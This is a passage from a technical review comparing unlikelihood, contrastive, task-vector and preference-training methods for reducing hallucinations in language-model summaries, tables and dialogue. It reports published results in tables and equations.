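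More plausible wrong answers helped more, but even unrelated ones raised accuracy to about 70%. When the question was which substance is a compound, a near miss was "salt water", an irrelevant answer was "reduce the energy requirements" (from another science question) and an unrelated one was "is playing the piano" (from another test). Since unrelated answers also helped, part of the benefit doesn't depend on learning which answers are false. Subtracting the second score may correct for how common an answer's wording is.

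On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. A language model wrote the wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so the second adapter could do well by recognising machine-written text. The jump may therefore not carry over to generating text, which Hamdan and Yuret note their two-part system can't easily do. With one negative per sentence, R2D2 already has 7,325 negatives on FeTaQA, far beyond the range where this jump occurred, and it still gained from having three per sentence.

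*Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation* reports large gains in generated text from one negative per example. It studies models that often translate into the wrong language when they have had no training on a particular pair of languages. The researchers took each correct translation, attached the tag of a randomly chosen wrong language and penalised every word. After 500 updates on one set of languages, the share of output in the wrong language fell from 62.2% to 2.2%. The baseline had the same amount of extra training without the penalty. They did not try more negatives per translation, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains would level off or decline. Writing in the wrong language is also a much more uniform mistake than picking the wrong king, and each negative shows the model the same pattern.

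In *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, a summarisation study, Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) kept the number of negatives at two and varied which two they used. For each hospital record or scientific paper, they made 66 candidate summaries, some faithful and some with deliberate errors, and picked two of each kind. They trained with a contrastive loss, which works on the model's internal representations instead of its word probabilities. The table shows the gain in a combined faithfulness score over ordinary fine-tuning, in standard deviations.

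| Candidates used in training | Clinical | Chemistry | Biomedical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | .133 | .085 | .165 | .128 |
| Easy (improbable false summaries) | .177 | .002 | .071 | .083 |
| Hard (probable false summaries) | .174 | .215 | .147 | .179 |

Hard negatives were best on average, but most of their advantage came from the chemistry papers. On clinical records they did better than random negatives but no better than easy ones, and on biomedical papers they did slightly worse than random ones. The hard sets also used the least probable faithful summaries, so the negatives may not account for all of the improvement. Chemists who checked abstracts of 25 papers found 1.90 errors per abstract after training on hard sets, compared with 3.24 after ordinary fine-tuning, but they ranked the hard-set abstracts slightly lower for relevance.

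The same study gives some evidence against the idea that negatives must be varied. Sets of candidates with similar wording improved faithfulness by .170 on average, compared with .121 for sets with varied wording. But candidates with similar wording can still contain different errors, so this result doesn't show whether 33 negatives that each name a different wrong king help more than three.

Negatives can also be too close to the reference, at least under DPO. Duong and colleagues found this on ToTTo by varying how often the model without the table chose the next word. When that model chose few of the words, DPO lowered the probability of the references along with that of the negatives, and the trained model began to repeat itself. When it chose most of them, the probability of the negatives collapsed quickly and the output was no more faithful than after ordinary fine-tuning.

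R2D2's swaps change only one name, so by this standard its false sentences should be too close to the true ones. Its loss avoids much of the problem by rewarding the words that the true and false sentences share, whereas DPO lowers the probability of the whole false sentence. Closeness may not be the only cause of the failure. Many of the "negatives" that Duong and colleagues produced with little interference were probably correct descriptions, so DPO was training the model against good sentences.

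## Contrastive learning on the same negative sentences

Contrastive learning can use the same false sentences without penalizing their words. It trains the decoder to represent correct sentences similarly to one another and differently from false ones, in the hope that it will then write fewer falsehoods. R2D2's detection task has a similar aim, but it evaluates one sentence at a time, whereas a contrastive loss compares several.

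### Turning a sentence into a vector

CLIFF, the news summariser whose negatives were described earlier, compares summaries of the same article. This requires at least two correct summaries, called positives, but the datasets supply only one per article. Cao and Wang therefore translate the reference summary into German and back automatically, and discard the result if it contains a new name or changes a quotation. This gave a second positive for 89% of the training articles in XSum but only 32% in CNN/Daily Mail. For the other articles, the loss as written has no pair of positives to compare.

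The decoder reads each summary by teacher forcing. Cao and Wang average the hidden states of its last layer over all the tokens and pass the average through a small neural network, which gives one vector $h$ per summary. They measure how alike two vectors are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For a positive $i$ and the other positive $j$, the loss is

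$$\ell_{ij} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_i, h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(h_i, h_k)/\tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over all the other summaries in the set, true and false. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter, and Cao and Wang set it to 1. Each positive takes a turn as $i$, and the total has the same weight as the ordinary likelihood loss.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference sentence about Sargon has a similarity of 0.90 to its back-translation and 0.99 to the false version with Erishum. With one negative and the reference as $i$, the loss is $-\log\bigl(e^{0.90}/(e^{0.90}+e^{0.99})\bigr)$, or 0.74. Training raises the first similarity and lowers the second, with a gradient of magnitude 0.52 on each. If the similarities change to 0.95 and 0.20, the loss falls to 0.39 and the gradient to 0.32. With $\tau = 0.1$, the gradient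 would be almost zero at those similarities.

This calculation doesn't use word probabilities. The false version starts out closer to the reference than the back-translation because it shares nearly all of the reference's words. The decoder reads from left to right, so its states for the false version and the reference are identical up to the false name. If the 20 shared states all pointed in the same direction, and the states at the two names were perpendicular to them and to each other, the two sentences' average states would still have a similarity of 0.998.

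The small network can magnify the remaining difference. Averaging over names only would also give the false name more weight, but it barely changed QuestEval scores when Cao and Wang tried it on swapped names. The score was 33.35 instead of 33.30 for BART, and 33.03 instead of 33.09 for PEGASUS.

Like the detection task, the contrastive loss acts on states computed after the decoder has read the name, so it can improve the choice of name only indirectly.

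### CLIFF's comparison with unlikelihood

Cao and Wang trained BART and PEGASUS on each type of negative with both losses. Their main score, QuestEval, also measures whether the summary contains answers to questions about the article, so it depends on coverage as well as faithfulness. Each pair in the table gives the unlikelihood score and then the contrastive score. "FactCC's negatives" are false summaries that other researchers made to train a consistency classifier.

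| Negatives | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/Daily Mail | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| FactCC's negatives | 32.93 / 33.15 | 50.60 / 51.02 | 32.79 / 32.96 | 50.63 / 51.00 |
| Entity swap | 32.90 / 33.30 | 49.77 / 51.05 | 32.88 / 33.09 | 50.43 / 51.16 |
| Mask and fill, name | 33.21 / 33.32 | 51.01 / 50.98 | 33.04 / 33.09 | 51.11 / 51.13 |
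| Mask and fill, relation | 33.18 / 33.35 | 51.00 / 51.03 | 33.08 / 33.06 | 51.14 / 51.17 |
| Regeneration, name | 32.41 / 33.15 | 50.97 / 51.04 | 32.89 / 33.09 | 51.11 / 50.99 |
| Regeneration, relation | 30.86 / 33.22 | 50.97 / 50.96 | 32.91 / 33.16 | 51.07 / 51.16 |
| Low-confidence summary | 32.01 / 33.35 | 50.82 / 51.05 | 31.66 / 33.21 | 50.92 / 50.85 |
| Other summaries in the batch | – / 33.18 | – / 50.99 | – / 32.64 | – / 51.03 |

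Contrastive learning scored higher in 12 of 14 comparisons with BART and 11 of 14 with PEGASUS, and Cao and Wang describe it as consistently better. But if each method uses its best negatives, the lead is only 0.03 to 0.14 points. The clearer advantage is reliability. Nine of the 28 unlikelihood models scored below ordinary fine-tuning, one of them by 2.2 points, while none of the contrastive models did. (The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant for all 14 PEGASUS models in the paired rows, but for only three of the 14 BART models.)

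ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score, also varied less with contrastive learning than with unlikelihood. For BART on XSum, it ranged from 35.6 to 36.7 with contrastive learning and from 32.0 to 37.2 with unlikelihood, compared with 37.14 with likelihood alone. The unlikelihood model with the highest ROUGE-L had the lowest QuestEval score, 30.86. On CNN/Daily Mail, the two methods had similar ROUGE-L scores.

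The last row is a useful control because its negatives are the other summaries in the training batch. For PEGASUS on CNN/Daily Mail, these negatives gave a gain of 0.82 points, compared with the best contrastive gain of 0.96, so most of the improvement there did not depend on carefully made falsehoods. On XSum, they gave only 0.14 points, compared with a best of 0.71.

Three people also compared summaries by BART models with those of the likelihood-only model, for 100 articles from each dataset. The table shows how often they judged each system's summaries more faithful or less faithful than the likelihood-only model's. The remaining judgments were ties.

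| System | XSum, more faithful | XSum, less faithful | CNN/Daily Mail, more faithful | CNN/Daily Mail, less faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood, mask and fill (names) | 26.3% | 11.7% | 17.3% | 3.0% |
| Contrastive, low-confidence summaries | 31.3% | 7.0% | 20.0% | 2.3% |
| Contrastive, other summaries in the batch | 21.7% | 10.3% | 20.7% | 2.3% |

Contrastive learning with low-confidence summaries outperformed unlikelihood on both datasets, but the two systems learned from different negatives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. The lead on XSum is also small, at 15 more favourable judgments out of 300. The judges found, though, that the contrastive models more often replaced a wrong detail with the right one.

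### A penalty on every word

Cao and Wang's unlikelihood loss penalised every token of a false summary and had the same weight as the likelihood loss. The two losses therefore conflicted over shared words, as described earlier, which may explain the weaker results of unlikelihood training. R2D2's loss largely avoids this conflict, so CLIFF's comparison does not test R2D2's method.

The results only partly fit this explanation. Unlikelihood training with swapped names, which change very little of the summary, took BART 1.2 points below ordinary fine-tuning on CNN/Daily Mail. But filling in a masked name also leaves most of the summary unchanged, and those negatives were among the best for unlikelihood, so something besides the conflict over shared words must matter.

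Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence. On CNN/Daily Mail, they compared applying their margin loss at every position with applying it only to the replaced words. Applying it at every position raised BART's QAGS score by 1.4 points, compared with 3.1 for the replaced words alone, and slightly lowered its QuestEval score.

They also trained a contrastive version on the same kind of negatives. It works in the encoder, which reads the article and the summary separately, and it moves the article's vector towards that of the true summary and away from that of the false one. (Their QuestEval scores are on a different scale from Cao and Wang's.)

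| Training | CNN/Daily Mail, QAGS | CNN/Daily Mail, QuestEval | XSum, QAGS | XSum, QuestEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 70.15 | 30.68 | 13.19 | 15.57 |
| With encoder contrast | 72.28 | 30.67 | 13.53 | 16.64 |
| With margin loss on replaced words | 73.22 | 30.79 | 13.27 | 16.73 |
| With both | 73.87 | 30.73 | 13.48 | 16.86 |

Here the margin loss on word probabilities did better than encoder contrast on CNN/Daily Mail, and the two were about level on XSum. This does not settle how unlikelihood training compares with CLIFF, since neither method was tested. But it suggests that contrastive learning loses much of its advantage when the competing loss does not penalize the correct words. For swaps and fills, the replaced words are already known, so it would be easy to compare CLIFF with an unlikelihood loss applied only to those words.

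### MixCL

*Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2022) proposes MixCL, a contrastive learning method for chatbots that discuss factual topics. The chatbot is given the conversation but no document, so it has to rely on facts stored in its parameters. Its errors are therefore mostly false claims about the world rather than departures from a source. When experts checked 200 replies by a fine-tuned BART, they found 24% factually wrong and 27% irrelevant or out of context. One reply dated *Jane Eyre* to 1891 instead of 1847.

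Training uses Wikipedia passages that are true and relevant to the conversation. The negatives are passages that a search tool wrongly retrieves for the same conversation, and passages that the model writes itself, filtered by an entailment classifier. A program then replaces a span of the true passage with one of the same type from the negative. For example, it changes the footballer Thierry Henry's birthplace from Paris to Montreal. It swaps names to imitate factual errors and other phrases to imitate irrelevant content.

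MixCL uses the same unlikelihood loss that R2D2 applies to its false sentences, and penalizes the tokens that come from the negative passage. Despite its name, it doesn't compare sentence vectors; Sun and colleagues count unlikelihood training as a kind of contrastive learning. Its results are therefore evidence about unlikelihood training on marked tokens in a task other than table description.

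Sun and colleagues tested it on Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of crowdsourced conversations. Knowledge F1 measures how many words a reply shares with the Wikipedia sentence that annotators linked to that turn.

| Training | Knowledge F1, familiar topics | Knowledge F1, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| MixCL | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Without model-written negatives | 21.7 | 17.5 |
| With random negatives | 20.8 | 17.4 |
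| Without the mixed loss | 19.1 | 16.9 |

Random negatives kept about half of the benefit. As with R2D2, it is unclear how much the penalty contributed, because the mixed loss also trains the model to write the true parts of the Wikipedia passages. That alone should increase overlap with Wikipedia.

Human ratings are a better test of factual accuracy. Three experts judged 89% of MixCL's replies on familiar topics factually correct, compared with 76% for BART. On new topics the figures were 87% and 82%, but with 100 examples that gap could be due to chance. A version of BART that looks up passages before replying scored 89% on familiar topics and 91% on new ones, so retrieval did at least as well as MixCL.

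### What the two methods need

Unlikelihood training on false words requires a record of which words are false. Contrastive learning only needs the sentence as a whole to be labeled false, so it can use a model's own summaries, in which the wrong words are hard to mark. But it also needs a second correct sentence for every source.

Contrastive learning also needs more memory than unlikelihood training. CLIFF uses five negatives per XSum article, so the model has to process up to seven summaries together before it can compute the loss. Unlikelihood training adds up a separate loss for each false sentence, so it can process them one at a time.

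Contrastive learning should work worst on long outputs with one wrong name, since the name contributes little to the average. If people wrote the true sentences and a model wrote the false ones, training may also separate their vectors by style, without using the source. Back-translation reduces this risk because the second positive is machine-written too.

Unlikelihood training should fail if the wrong words are marked, or if each word is right on its own and only the relation between them is false. Both unlikelihood training and contrastive learning are unsafe if a sentence labeled false is true.

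In *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) combined token-level unlikelihood with a contrastive loss on whole replies. They wanted to reduce copying, because BART-large often pasted the Wikipedia passage it was given into the conversation. This is a fault of style, since copied text is usually faithful.

Training with both the unlikelihood and contrastive losses cut the share of mostly copied replies on familiar topics from 52.3% to 7.9%. The share was 22.5% without the contrastive loss and 37.8% without the unlikelihood loss. It was 22.4% when the contrastive loss used only other replies in the batch as negatives, so that loss helped only when the negatives included mostly copied replies. Yang and colleagues report that computing hidden states for these extra replies slowed training.

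### Tests on larger models

CLIFF's gains have mostly not carried over to larger models. In 2025, Duong and colleagues adapted it to decoder-only models and tested it on two of R2D2's datasets and on news. They used the negatives in which BART fills in two related phrases. The table gives entailment-based scores for Llama 2 7B, with their own method, SCOPE, for comparison.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | CLIFF | SCOPE |
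|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo | 46.42 | 46.69 | 51.88 |
| FeTaQA | 39.06 | 39.67 | 42.97 |
| XSum | 56.25 | 57.46 | 65.10 |

None of CLIFF's gains was statistically significant, and with Llama 2 13B it scored lower on FeTaQA than ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4 judged CLIFF's FeTaQA answers more faithful than the fine-tuned model's in 20.9% of cases and less faithful in 20.4%. CLIFF did better on XSum, where the figures were 50.6% and 37.4%. Duong and colleagues suspect that the size and design of newer models limit CLIFF, and that a method made for summaries suits tables less well. SCOPE, which uses preference training, gained more, but it also used different negatives. Duong and colleagues did not test unlikelihood training.

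*SI-FACT* (Fu, 2025) reports larger gains from nearly the same contrastive loss on Llama 3 8B. The model writes its own training examples. For each question about a short passage, it rewords the right answer once and writes three bad answers, which add an unsupported detail, contradict the passage or do not address the question. The loss compares the hidden states at the last token.

The tests give the model a passage that contradicts what it already knows and measure how often it follows the passage. On one test, this rate rose from 57.3% to 76.0%, while the best competing method, which favours words made more likely by the passage during decoding, reached 69.8%. On the other, it rose from 39.9% to 54.2%, slightly above the competing method's 52.9%. Performance peaked with 1,000 training examples. But Fu did not compare the method with ordinary fine-tuning or unlikelihood training on the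 same data, so the gain may not come from contrastive learning. Following a misleading passage is also a different skill from reading the right row of a table.

*Ground What You See* (2026) reports improvements on hallucination tests for models that handle images, but its contrastive loss groups training examples by how they affect one another's learning, not by whether they are true.

### Ranking whole outputs

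Some newer methods contrast a model's scores for complete outputs rather than its hidden states. *BRIDO* (2025) extends BRIO, a summariser that learns to give more probability to the better of several candidate summaries. BRIO ranks the candidates by their similarity to the reference, which can reward unsupported details because many references contain them. BRIDO ranks candidates by their similarity to one another, on the assumption that a hallucinated detail will appear in only a few. On XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, *BRIDO* reports a significant improvement in consistency, as scored by a language model.

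This approach needs no artificially created false sentences, but it depends on the model being right more often than wrong. If the correct king is Puzur-Ashur II, and three of five candidates name him while two name Erishum, each correct candidate agrees with two others and each false one with only one, so training favours the correct answer. If three name Erishum and two name Puzur-Ashur II, training favours the error.

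Checking summaries against the source can help prevent this. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, choose among finished summaries by how well each agrees with the other candidates and how consistent it is with the article. Human judges preferred the results to those of other systems. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, instead use several unreliable metrics to rank pairs of similarly worded summaries, and drop the pairs on which the metrics disagree.

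*DreamRealm* (2026) applies a contrastive loss to answers about images. If $s_+$ is the model's score for the correct answer and $s_j^-$ its score for the $j$-th of $M$ false ones, the loss is

$$-s_+ + \lambda \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{(s_j^- - s_+)/\tau}\Bigr)$$

The first term is ordinary training on the correct answer. The second term shrinks towards zero as the correct answer's score rises further above the scores of all the false ones. The second term has the same form as the loss that Jiang and colleagues proposed for single words, and with one false answer it becomes a pairwise preference loss.

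Where possible, *DreamRealm* also pairs a false answer with an edited image in which that answer is true. The same answer is then right for one image and wrong for the other, so the model has to use the image to decide. Something similar should work for tables. Swapping the names Erishum I and Puzur-Ashur II in the list of kings would make the false sentence about Sargon true, so the model could not learn to reject it by its wording alone.

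## Penalising errors that current models make themselves

Most of the negatives described so far were correct sentences that a program or a model then made false. Researchers can instead mark the mistakes a model makes in its own writing and penalise those. In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Sicong Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) did this with four language models, and unlikelihood training made all four more faithful.

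### The case against manufactured errors

Huang, Yan and colleagues object to manufactured negatives partly because these are made from a dataset's reference summaries, and people often prefer a language model's summary to the reference. They also argue that manufactured errors often differ from the errors models make, which vary with the kind of text. Finally, they object that contrastive learning ignores where the error is, though usually only a few words are wrong.

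That last complaint doesn't apply to R2D2, which penalises only the replaced words, but the others do. In one conversation from their data, Pam asks Robert to collect some balloons, and Robert tells her to text him the address of the store. A model fine-tuned only on faithful summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address. The names are right and the conversation does mention the address, but the roles are reversed. A program that swaps names is unlikely to produce this error.

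*Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) points out that some phrases in a hospital summary matter far more than others. Corrupting the less important ones may therefore do little to improve the accuracy that patients need.

### Collecting and marking real errors

Huang, Yan and colleagues had Llama 3.2 1B, SmolLM2 1.7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B summarise news articles from CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, and messenger conversations from the SAMSum dataset. GPT-4o then compared each summary with its source and listed any unfaithful passages. The 64,219 summaries with no such passages became positive training examples, and the other 47,678 became negative ones.

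The smallest model made far more errors than the largest. On SAMSum, GPT-4o marked errors in 83% of the summaries by Llama 3.2 1B and 30% of those by Llama 3.1 8B. Even when the largest model's summaries were unfaithful, the marked words made up only 8% to 23% of the text, depending on the dataset.

A marked passage can be longer than the error in it. One of the worked examples in GPT-4o's instructions marks "the jet made an evasive maneuver", because investigators had not established this. Penalising the whole passage also penalises "the" and "jet", so harmless words are still penalised, though on a smaller scale.

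The errors are real, but most of them come from models other than the one being trained. The paper describes training every model on the whole dataset, but Llama 3.1 8B generated only 15% of the negative examples and Llama 3.2 1B generated 36%.

### Three ways to use the marked words

Let $S^+$ be a faithful summary and $H$ the marked tokens in an unfaithful one. The unlikelihood version minimises

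$$-(1-\epsilon)\sum_{t \in S^+} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) \;-\; \epsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log\bigl(1 - p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)\bigr)$$

where $\epsilon$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the negatives. The unmarked words of an unfaithful summary play no part, so the model never learns to continue a false claim. But the data also contain no correction for a marked word, so the loss lowers its probability without indicating what should replace it. R2D2 has the reference sentence for that.

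Gradient ascent uses the same formula with $+\epsilon \sum_{t \in H} \log p_\theta$ as its second term. It is unstable because it pushes hardest on words that are already improbable.

Task vector negation changes the model's weights directly. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a model on toxic text and subtracted the resulting vector from the original weights, which made the model less toxic. Huang, Yan and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones, then combined them:

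$$\theta_{\text{res}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\epsilon)\,\tau_{\text{pos}} - \epsilon\,\tau_{\text{neg}}$$

Both copies also learn things that have nothing to do with faithfulness, such as how long a summary should be. Write this shared part as $s$, so that $\tau_{\text{pos}} = s + p$ and $\tau_{\text{neg}} = s + n$. The total change to the weights is then

$$(1-2\epsilon)\,s + (1-\epsilon)\,p - \epsilon\,n$$

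At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the value in the main experiments, the model keeps only 40% of the shared part. At 0.5 it keeps none, and above that the shared part reverses. This may be why the method does worse with larger weights, though these models could already summarise before fine-tuning, so losing the shared part would harm them less.

*Elastic Weight Removal for Faithful and Abstractive Dialogue Generation* (2023) refines the idea for conversations about a given document by scaling each part of the task vector by its Fisher information, an estimate of how much the corresponding weight affects the model's predictions. This gave more faithful replies than plain subtraction, according to both automatic scores and human raters.

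### What the four models gained

The baseline in these experiments learned only from the faithful summaries. G-Eval, the main score, is GPT-4o's rating of how consistent a summary is with its source, from 1 to 5. These are the results on SAMSum:

| Model | Baseline | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vector negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.035 | 4.094 | 4.166 | 4.010 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 4.170 | 4.176 | 4.342 | 4.231 |
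| OLMo 2 7B | 4.528 | 4.546 | 4.675 | 4.733 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.581 | 4.641 | 4.749 | 4.760 |

Unlikelihood training did best on the two smaller models and task vector negation on the two larger ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods differ by 0.011, or about nine points in total over 819 conversations, which is too small to show that either is better.

On both news datasets, unlikelihood had the highest G-Eval score for all four models. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and dataset, it gained 0.16 points over the baseline, compared with 0.07 for task vector negation and 0.03 for gradient ascent. Task vector negation lowered Llama 3.2 1B's score below the baseline on all three datasets.

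The methods also differ in how much weight they can put on the negatives. Gradient ascent helped only at about $\epsilon = 0.01$, and larger values eventually destroyed the model's ability to write coherent text. Task vector negation tolerated moderate values. Unlikelihood still gave consistent improvements at 0.7, where the negatives have more than twice the weight of the positives. Unlikelihood is therefore much easier to use, since a badly chosen weight does little harm.

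### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4o both marked the errors and scored the results. If it misses some type of error, training will not correct that error and G-Eval will not count it. If it marks something harmless as an error, the models learn to avoid it and score higher for doing so. AlignScore, which comes from a separate model trained to compare texts, provides some independent support, since unlikelihood beat the baseline on it in all 12 combinations. However, task vector negation scored higher than unlikelihood on AlignScore in five of the 12, including all three with Llama 3.1 8B.

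BARTScore, which is based on a text's probability under BART, gave conflicting results. For Llama 3.1 8B on SAMSum, it ranked the four systems in exactly the opposite order to G-Eval, from −3.143 for the baseline to −3.213 for task vector negation (higher is better). Huang, Yan and colleagues suspect that training a model to lower token probabilities also lowers BARTScore, and draw no conclusions from the metric. That explanation seems incomplete, because the probabilities come from a fixed BART model, not the summariser. The conflict also mainly concerns task vector negation, which lowered BARTScore in almost every case, while unlikelihood training raised it in nine of 12.

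Huang, Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established how reliable GPT-4o's marking is. Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *ATLANTIS at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), an entry in a competition to find hallucinated passages in answers, reports that prompting a large model generally beat fine-tuning a smaller one, but that the task remains difficult and results vary widely by language. *ToolHACE* (2026), which covers answers based on the output of software tools, found that detectors trained on its own data located errors better than models not trained on it.

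The newer *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) doesn't rely on a prompted judge alone. It gives a token more weight as a hallucination if a verifier finds no support for the surrounding words, and if the model gives the token a low average probability over several randomised runs. The second signal could miss errors that the model makes confidently. An unlikelihood penalty would act most strongly on those errors, so the signal may be a poor match for the penalty.

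The biggest gap in the evidence concerns the original objection, because Huang, Yan and colleagues did not train any model on manufactured errors. Their results show that training on marked real errors helps, but not that it helps more than training on swapped names. They also leave a comparison with preference training to future work.

### Removing a word and changing little else

A penalty on a marked word doesn't determine which words gain the lost probability. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, address this by specifying the whole distribution that the model should have afterwards. They take the original model's probabilities $p^o$ at a position, set those of the marked tokens $\mathcal{N}$ to zero and rescale the rest to add up to one:

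$$p^{\text{new}}(v) = \frac{p^o(v)}{1 - \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}} p^o(u)} \quad (v \notin \mathcal{N}), \qquad p^{\text{new}}(v) = 0 \quad (v \in \mathcal{N})$$

This is the smallest change that removes the marked tokens, if the size of a change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For any distribution $q$ that gives the marked tokens no probability,

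$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p^o) = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p^{\text{new}}) - \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_{u \in \mathcal{N}} p^o(u)\Bigr)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = p^{\text{new}}$.

The training text is the original model's own output. At each position $t$, training pulls the new model towards a target:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t\ \text{unmarked}} D\bigl(p^o_t \,\|\, p_{\theta,t}\bigr) + \alpha \sum_{t\ \text{marked}} D\bigl(p^{\text{new}}_t \,\|\, p_{\theta,t}\bigr)$$

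Here $D$ is the KL divergence in either direction, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the marked positions. At unmarked positions, the model learns to keep its original predictions. The method needs a copy of the original model in memory only during training.

With the divergence in the direction written here, the first step at a marked token is identical to an unlikelihood step. Both raise the logit of every other token $i$ by $p_i\,p_{\text{neg}}/(1-p_{\text{neg}})$. Later steps differ because the divergence's target stays fixed, while each unlikelihood step starts from the model's latest probabilities and favours whichever token has already gained. The earlier four-token example shows the difference. The last column applies the unlikelihood loss alone, with a step size of 1.

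| Token | Original model | Target of targeted negative training | After ten unlikelihood steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right king | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Wrong king, penalised | 0.45 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Another wrong king | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| The rest | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The fixed target keeps the right king four times as probable as the remaining wrong one, whereas unlikelihood makes him more than 11 times as probable. As before, the larger ratio helps only because the right king started ahead. The fixed target wouldn't correct a wrong order either, because it preserves the relative probabilities of the unmarked options, right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that similar unmarked errors could become more common.

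### Tests on T5 and PaLM 2

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on T5-base, the model that R2D2 uses, after fine-tuning it on XSum. A program checked each summary for names that it could not find in the article, and it found them in 21.3% of the original outputs. Like other entity matching, it misses wrong names that come from the article, such as Erishum.

The table compares methods at settings that cut the flagged share by at least three quarters. The second column measures word overlap with the original model's summaries, to show how much else changed. The last two columns count two obvious faults, repeated words and mid-sentence question marks, in about 11,300 summaries.

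| Training | BLEU against original output | Flagged | Repeated words | Stray question marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100 | 21.3% | 76 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | 32.8 | 3.1% | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 50.3 | 3.4% | 127 | 324 |
| Targeted negative training | 49.2 | 3.7% | 99 | 67 |

Both baselines also used likelihood training on the unmarked words. Without it, the model generated nonsense after a few steps. Unlikelihood training changed the summaries about as much as the targeted method did, but left nearly five times as many stray question marks.

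Targeted negative training had a clearer advantage for smaller corrections. Neither baseline scored above 54 BLEU against the original output at any penalty weight, while some versions of the targeted method stayed much closer to the original but removed fewer errors. On PaLM 2 1B, a decoder-only model, the targeted method was better up to a 50% reduction in errors. Beyond that, the baselines preserved more of the original wording but introduced many more obvious faults.

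The same experiments show how much negative examples can add to data cleaning. Further fine-tuning T5 on XSum without the flagged references lowered the share of flagged summaries only to 13.6%, and it changed the summaries about as much as unlikelihood training did.

Zhang and colleagues also provide rare evidence that a model's own errors make better negative examples than text from another source. In a second task, they trained T5 to avoid toxic replies, using either marked replies by the model or marked comments by people. For the same reduction in toxicity, every method changed the model's other behaviour less when it learned from the model's own replies. This result may not fully apply to tasks based on tables, because toxicity is easier to recognise without a source than a factual error is.

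### Preference training on faithful and unfaithful pairs

Preference training uses the same kind of data as contrastive learning, a correct text and a false one, but compares their probabilities. DPO, described earlier, is the most familiar version. For a faithful text $y^+$ and an unfaithful one $y^-$, the loss from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

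where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) gives the DPO gradient as proportional to the gradient of $\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$ minus that of $\log p_\theta(y^- \mid x)$. In the two sentences about Sargon, the terms for the words before the last name cancel, so DPO neither rewards nor penalises those words, while R2D2 trains the model on them in every copy.

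At the name itself, DPO rewards only the gap in log-probability between the right name and Erishum. Suppose the original model gives the right name a probability of 0.5 and Erishum 0.3, and that $\beta = 0.1$. The table compares two possible outcomes of training.

| | Right name | Erishum | DPO loss | Likelihood plus unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.69 | 1.05 |
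| Right name rises | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Both names fall | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 1.40 |

DPO prefers the last outcome, in which the right name has lost half its probability. The combined loss strongly prefers the middle one.

Despite this weakness, DPO improved faithfulness in SCOPE, a method by Duong and colleagues that makes negatives by mixing a fine-tuned model with one that does not receive the source. These are the results for Llama 2 7B. For the first four datasets, an entailment model scores faithfulness and BLEU measures overlap with the reference. For the others, AlignScore scores faithfulness and ROUGE-L measures overlap.

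| Dataset | Faithfulness, ordinary fine-tuning | Faithfulness, SCOPE | Overlap, ordinary fine-tuning | Overlap, SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToTTo (tables) | 46.42 | 51.88 | – | – |
| FeTaQA (tables) | 39.06 | 42.97 | 39.72 | 38.96 |
| WebNLG (lists of facts) | 79.36 | 83.42 | 48.37 | 48.16 |
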